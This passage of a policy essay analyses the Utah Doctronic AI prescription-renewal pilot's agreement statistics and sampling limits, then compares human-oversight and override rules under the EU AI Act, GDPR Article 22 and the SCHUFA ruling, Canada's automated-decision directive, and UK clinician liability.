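The office wrote in its data sheet that it welcomes caution in a new system and is not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. To do this safely, the AI would have to distinguish the 87 unnecessary escalations from the 193 appropriate ones. If it approved half of the 280 at random, the share of its renewals that physicians questioned would rise from 9% to about 19%. Physicians would also need to measure agreement again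 after any such change, because the existing results describe the AI before it was changed.

### How 91% became 97%

When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, and so could overturn objections but not approvals. This figure therefore could not have been below 91%. If the second physician had instead reviewed all of 100 recommended renewals and objected to six that the first had approved, the figure could have been below 91%.

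| Who approves the renewal | Renewals |
|---|---|
| Both physicians | 85 |
| Only the first | 6 |
| Only the second | 6 |
| Neither | 3 |

Each physician approves 91 of the 100 renewals, but 97 are approved by at least one physician and 85 by both. All three rates come from the same reviews of the same AI, but Doctronic's procedure could produce only the 91% and the 97%. The UK government's comparison of its Consult tool with two expert groups had a similar flaw, because it counted a match with either group as agreement.

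The second physician sided with the AI in about six of every nine disputed cases, so many of the first physician's objections were ones on which physicians disagree. In the remaining 3% of recommended renewals, or about 22 of every 1,000 requests, neither physician was satisfied. If the AI had acted alone, between 22 and 65 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal that physicians wanted to look into further. The lower figure uses the second physician's judgement and the higher figure uses the first's.

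The 91% may also include mistakes that the AI and the first physician both made. An outside physician could look for them by reviewing a random sample of all the AI's recommendations without knowing what the first physician had decided.

### What the reviewers knew

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and they saw the AI's recommendation as they did so. Both facts could raise the agreement rate, even if the physicians were careful. The company needs good results to move to the next phase, and reviewers tend to agree with a tool more when they can see its answer, as happened with the consultation tool CAT.

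Doctronic could have avoided the second problem at no risk to patients. Its physicians had to review every case anyway, so they could have recorded their own decision before opening the AI's. The agreement does not require this, and it includes no silent stage.

The physicians also relied on the information that the AI had collected. Surescripts can show which prescriptions a patient has filled, but according to the office's May memorandum, such a record may lack information such as kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, and hospital notes recording that a doctor stopped the drug. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both wrongly approve the renewal.

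The office accepts that this history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats, but points out that ordinary renewals are often made with little information. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, telehealth doctors may never have seen the patient's records, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. Requiring full records from Doctronic would hold the AI to a higher standard than these alternatives. It would also exclude some of the people who might benefit most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

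The office therefore proposed a compromise. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would recommend sharing their health records or having a free telehealth appointment, and would record the reason if the patient declined. This seems a sensible way to keep access open, but patients who decline would still get renewals based on less complete records. The agreement rate should be published separately for patients with and without full records, because a physician with the full records has a better chance of noticing what the AI missed.

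Comparing the AI with ordinary care would also require evidence about patient outcomes. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If faster renewals help people keep taking their medicines, the AI could do some harm and still be better than the current system. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had anecdotal reports of conveniences such as round-the-clock access and support in several languages.

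### The company's earlier figure of 99.2%

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI's treatment plans with clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The company reported in its proposal to the state that the plans aligned in 99.2% of cases. In Utah, physicians questioned 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, about eleven times the 0.8% rate at which the plans had differed in the earlier study.

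This does not mean that the AI got worse, because the tasks are different. An urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, while a renewal depends on how a long-term treatment is going and whether anything has changed. The measures also differ. In the urgent-care study, the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of the 500 cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. In at least 91 cases, then, the two disagreed about the diagnosis but had treatment plans that counted as aligned. That can be reasonable, since two viral infections may both call for rest and fluids, but the high match on treatment could hide a good deal of disagreement about the diagnosis.

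Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The study was a reasonable basis for trying the AI under supervision, but it provided little evidence about renewing a blood-pressure drug for someone who last saw a doctor a year ago.

### From approving each case to checking a sample

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no dangerous recommendations. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% of renewals. If the reviewers notice only half of the dangerous recommendations, that limit doubles. Under the new rule, the limit applies separately to each group of medicines. If physicians reviewed phase two's 1,000 patients, with one renewal each, and found no dangerous recommendations, the limit would fall to 0.3%.

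Reports of harm are even less informative at this stage. The office stated about three months in that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but a physician had authorised every renewal, so that record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. The important number for phase two is how many dangerous recommendations the physicians stopped. The closest evidence is Doctronic's own analysis of the disagreements, in which it rated them as "no risk," "minor risk," or "minor-to-moderate risk." An outside team that tried to misuse the system also found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

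Each phase changes what a physician's review can achieve. In phase one, a physician who spots a mistake can prevent it. In phase two, the physician still reviews every case, but the patient may already have the pills. The Department of Commerce says this review takes place soon after the prescription is issued, but the agreement sets no deadline. A review within hours could often prevent harm, but by the end of the month it would usually be too late.

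In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals get no physician review unless someone escalates them. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Even when the sample includes one, physicians won't know which other patients are at risk unless they search for similar cases. Sampling can detect a common mistake or a sudden decline in quality but offers little protection against rare errors.

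A better sample would include more of the riskier drugs. The May memorandum proposes stricter rules for some of them. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, certain neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. These patients would also need a physician visit after about 90 days and then twice a year. The AI could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list of drugs the AI can renew. According to the office's FAQ, flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, have since been removed.

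### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without one could stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

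The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board has only an advisory role. They invited the board to look at agreement rates and escalations as the data came in.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, provided the physicians' reviews were careful. It is a weaker answer to the board's wider objection about what happens when physicians no longer review each case in advance. A suspension in April would have stopped the stage that was producing evidence. The board had better grounds for asking that phase two wait until someone outside the company had examined that evidence.

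The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, took roughly this position in June, writing to the board that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI can safely work alone. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or performs worse for some groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which supported the suspension, similarly feared that supervision could become rubber-stamping, and wanted regulators to require records of when clinicians intervene, override the AI or reject its output. Such records would be useful, but the loan and bail studies showed that override counts mean little until someone checks which overrides were right.

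Michelle Mello of Stanford University raised some of these problems before the results came out. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello noted that evidence from before the launch was limited and that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. Mello also pointed out that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability, and that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups on other problems. According to TechTarget, Mello is also concerned that a vendor may substantially change a tool after it is accepted without facing the same scrutiny again.

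The state has since dealt with part of this. It published the five-month results, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review of the cases. The office states in its FAQ that it verifies the key figures companies send it, but it does not give the findings of that review. The May memorandum proposed deleting the clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting the cap on damages for renewals in the pilot. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, but it is still unknown whether this brings patients in for check-ups as often as an expired prescription does.

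### Where the pilot stands, and the ones that followed

Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, the latest phase on record. The 12-month term ended in October 2026, and according to the office's FAQ, any continuation is a separate decision. Neither the FAQ nor the state's October announcements record an extension or a move to phase two.

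By then the state had approved other pilots, including Legion Health's AI, which renews maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as antidepressants. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more that the office announced on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Nolla Health will prescribe creams and other topical treatments for acne, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can issue a patient's first prescription as well as renewals.

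August AI's pilot applies lessons the state learned from Doctronic's. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) lists a new formula for rating the risk of each prescription, better links to health records, clearer accountability for the company, and outside evaluators. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, August AI will begin with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148. The evaluators will assess a product's likely benefits and failures, but the state will still decide which companies to admit. A medical board working group now advises the office on these proposals. Bill Hamilton, a board member, said this is not blanket approval.

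Some of the newer agreements also set numerical thresholds for reducing physician review, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives Legion's thresholds in a comparison of the two refill pilots, and Holland & Knight gives Nolla's.

| Pilot | Condition for reducing physician review |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in a medicine group and the office's approval, with no published pass mark |
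| Legion Health | More than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, then more than 99% on the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

Doctronic's 91% score would miss both numerical thresholds. Its 97% score would meet Nolla's threshold but not Legion's, so an agreement needs to specify how to count second reviews as well as what score to reach.

A very high pass mark can also be too strict. The two physicians disagreed with each other on at least 6% of Doctronic's recommended renewals. If Legion's reviewers differ as much, even an excellent AI would struggle to agree with a single physician on more than 98% of requests, unless the physician tended to defer to it. Legion's narrower range of drugs may reduce these differences. Chance also affects whether an AI passes. The gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, so an AI whose true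 agreement rate was 97% would pass about one time in eight.

Nolla's second condition is closer to what patients need. A hard stop is a case that the AI must hand to a physician immediately because the patient should not get the drug. Missing one is a serious error that a high overall agreement rate cannot make up for. But the test is weak if few such patients apply. If ten apply and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of hard stops, at the usual 95% confidence. The company could test the AI on many more such cases, without putting anyone at risk, by adding invented patients with known hard stops to the review.

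## Legal rules on human oversight and override

Utah set the terms of physician review in an agreement with one company, while the European Union wrote general duties into its 2024 AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hiring tests, loan scores and scan readers could qualify. Simple points scales may not, because the Act's definition of an AI system excludes rules written entirely by people.

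The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the tool, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a clot detector is a deployer, while a ministry that builds its own risk score can be both provider and deployer.

### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the main oversight rule, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Providers can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

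The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. A radiologist, for example, would need to know if the maker had never tested the software on children.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. This requires only that they know about the bias, not that they can resist it. A provider could arguably comply by supplying a warning and a short training module, which might not have helped the experienced radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms.

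Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. For a risk score, this means knowing what a 6 out of 6 predicts and how often that prediction is wrong. They must also be able to interrupt the system safely, such as with a stop button.

The override clause covers deciding "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing an output requires reviewing it early enough to undo the consequence. The clause fits poorly with a one-way rule like VioGén's, under which police officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. Spain could reply that the one-way rule is proportionate because it protects women, but the point is untested.

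Article 14 sets no minimum override rate and no test of whether overrides are correct. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and predicts that compliance testing will be complex. A provider could at least plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject, which would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

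### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, 40 false matches get through. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always copies it, 200 get through, the same as with one checker. In practice, the number would probably be between 40 and 200 even if the checkers never spoke, because the same blurred image can mislead both.

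EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities by treating it as disproportionate. Some of the most likely users may therefore never have to follow it. Under another rule, police who use these systems to search recorded material may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

### What the deployer must do

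The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the tool.

| Matter | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Enables them to understand, question, override and stop the system | Appoints people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| Oversight measures | Builds them in or specifies them | Follows the instructions and organises staff to carry them out |
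| Problems in use | Designs the system so that overseers can detect them | Monitors use, reports serious incidents and suspends a system that may present a risk |

Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary support". It doesn't mention time or staffing, but it is hard to see how support could exclude them. A hospital that gives its radiologists no time to use an override button would therefore have a problem under the article, even if the provider supplied an excellent button.

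Deployers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. They must tell people if a system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a hiring or credit tool, makes or assists decisions about them.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, normally at least six months. That is too short to judge most overrides in lending or breast screening, where a default or a missed cancer may take years to appear. An organisation that wants to learn from its overrides would have to keep the relevant records longer, within the limits of privacy law. It would also have to collect more than the Act requires, since neither article makes staff record their own answer before seeing the tool's, or give a reason for an override, as Kentucky's judges had to when they set money bail against a recommendation.

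### When these duties begin

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
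|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the start date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it. Suppose a bank begins using a credit-scoring system in November 2027. If the design stays the same, the bank and the developer may never have to follow Articles 14 and 26 for that system. The exemption covers the type and model, so another bank could buy the same product in 2029 and also be exempt. A significant improvement to the design ends the exemption, so the rule gives developers a reason not to make one. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

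Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The amendment weakened this duty, which originally required them to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates enforcement of the duty from August 2026.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that is now in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person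 obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the exemption created by the word "solely" in Article 22. The word seems to exempt every decision-support tool, since a person makes the final decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its business partners made the decisions.

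The Court applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The processing was automated because software had produced the score. The effect was significant because, according to the German court's findings, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score that plays such a determining role is therefore itself an automated decision.

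Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people could be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA could refuse to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore places duties on the company that makes the score, even if a bank employee signs the refusal, so calling a product "decision support" does not settle its legal status.

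### If staff almost never override

A high overall agreement rate does not show whether a score plays a determining role. The Court looked at outcomes after a low score, which can differ greatly from outcomes across all applications. Here are two invented lenders, each with 10,000 applicants.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low scores refused | 990 | 600 |
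| High scores | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| High scores approved | 7,200 | 8,910 |
| Overall agreement with the score | 81.9% | 95.1% |

Lender A's staff depart from the score more often than Lender B's, but they refuse 99% of applicants with low scores. Lender B's staff agree with the score on 95% of applications, yet they still lend to four in ten people with low scores. Lender A is therefore much more like the banks in the SCHUFA case.

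Even a 99% refusal rate does not prove that the score determines the refusals. If loan officers would have refused 970 of the same 1,000 people without seeing the score, the score changes few decisions. A lender with silent-mode records showing this would have a better argument that its staff decide for themselves. It is uncertain how a court would treat that argument, because the CJEU set no percentage and did not have to separate reliance on the score from independent agreement with it.

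The SCHUFA case also involved two organisations, a score producer and a lender. When one organisation makes both the score and the decision, the issue is whether its staff play a real part. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces the UK's version of the rule, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Guidance from European data protection authorities similarly discounts a token human step. The older finding that 95% of VioGén's risk levels were kept would raise the same question, although a separate EU directive covers police data.

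An organisation in this position could accept that its tool makes automated decisions, find a legal basis for them and give people a real way to contest them. Or it could change the work so that staff form their own view first and have the time and information to defend it. Setting a quota of overrides would be a mistake, because overriding an accurate tool at random makes decisions worse.

### Canada's four impact levels

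Canada avoids the argument about "solely" because its rules for federal departments also cover systems that only support a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says they apply to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final say. Before using one, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four levels, each with its own requirements. The main requirements in the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were as follows.

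| Level | Likely impact | Human involvement | Outside review and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | System may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | System may decide alone | At least one form of peer review |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People intervene during the process and make the final decision | At least one form of peer review, approval by the department's head |
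| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | People intervene during the process and make the final decision | At least two forms of peer review, approval by the Treasury Board |

This reserves reviewers' time for decisions that could do lasting harm. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds that carrying out the required measures does not lower a project's level. A department therefore can't escape the stricter rules by promising human review.

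Departments answer the assessment's questions themselves, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that has studied its system less could therefore end up with a lower level and fewer checks. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, but that person may add nothing to the system's answer.

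### Can people do what the rules expect?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that staff could depart from the tool, and others required "meaningful" human input. All assumed that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the experiments Green reviewed suggested that they generally cannot.

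Green's second step is to argue that oversight rules relying on that assumption can legitimise tools that agencies should reject. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed tool decide alone may adopt it once an officer has to approve each result. The approval makes the tool seem safe, even though the officer catches few of its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer.

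Green proposes moving the main check from individual staff to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could then adopt the tool only if the public reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process. Canada's published assessments meet part of this proposal, but they don't require a public vote or evidence that human reviewers improve decisions.

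One reply to Green is that the AI Act does not depend on overseers alone. Article 14 aims in particular at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. Another is that people sometimes oversee tools well. The evidence on bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct supports Green, but loan evaluators who decided first and then saw the algorithm's answer did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. In Germany's screening study, radiologists rejected many of the AI's safety-net alerts, and those they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These results support Green's demand that an agency test its own arrangement before relying on it, but not a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

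The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decision-making in 2025. The paper broadly treats oversight as effective only if the person has the means to intervene, enough information about the system and the case, the freedom to depart from the output, and reasons to do the job properly. This is a more useful test than whether a human is present. For example, Doctronic's physicians could block any renewal in the first phase of Utah's agreement, but they worked for the company that needed good results to move to the next phase. An agency could still meet all of these conditions with staff who make poor overrides, so the evidence Green requests would still be needed.

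Green's democratic review would be slow for a tool whose developer updates it every few months, and voters or legislators may be no better at judging a risk score than the officials who use it. Because the review applies to government, it also offers little to a private hospital or bank.

### Who is liable when clinician and tool disagree

Staff may also follow a tool because they fear being sued. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report on Shared CAIRE, a UK project on how AI advice affects clinicians. Experienced doctors held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. One of the simulated tools they used only displayed relevant facts and risks, while others recommended a treatment or had already talked to the patient. Other clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were acceptable, much as expert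 witnesses might in a negligence case.

The doctors and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable if a patient was harmed. Lawton and colleagues think this is correct under current UK law. Doctors may have to explain in court why they rejected a recommendation. They will probably still bear the blame if they follow a bad one, because UK product liability law, which dates from 1987, is hard to apply to AI. The EU has updated its rules, but the changes do not cover the UK. The white paper calls the clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, which draws heat away from other parts of a machine.

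Legal risk can therefore raise doctors' agreement with an AI tool without improving care. The white paper cites research in which jurors found it more reasonable for a doctor to accept even an unusual AI recommendation than to reject one. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that the tool is wrong, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. Overriding the tool is better for the patient. But if the doctor expects to be sued twice as often after a harmful override as after harmful compliance, the doctor's relative legal risk is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for complying, so complying is safer for the doctor.

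Doctors may not anticipate how hard it will feel to disagree with an AI tool. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, cited in the white paper, 54% felt confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. In the mock consultations, several doctors who disagreed with the tool described doubt, guilt or a loss of confidence. Lawton and colleagues recommend guidance stating that clinicians need not defer to a tool as they might to a senior colleague. They also want developers to explain what a tool is for, what data it was trained on and what thresholds it uses.

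Their most far-reaching recommendation is that health services should use only tools that provide information without recommending a treatment, until product liability law changes. The doctors generally preferred this design, which would avoid the awkward record of a rejected recommendation. Their preference is weak evidence that patients would do better, and one doctor found it unpleasant to disagree with the tool even in this version. The MPS Foundation, which funded the project, has ties to an organisation that defends doctors against claims, though that does not make the project's legal analysis wrong.

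Information may be hard to separate from a recommendation. The preferred design could still show a risk score, such as the chance that a mother's womb will tear during labour. If doctors ordered a caesarean almost every time the score passed a certain level, the score would work much like a recommendation. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as a decision for a similar reason.

In the longer term, the white paper proposes sharing liability with the people who design, build and deploy the tool, while leaving clinicians responsible for their own part. Developers would then have more reason to fix a tool that often misleads its users. The effect on overrides would depend on how courts divided the blame, since a doctor who still expected to carry most of it would have the same reason to follow the tool's advice.
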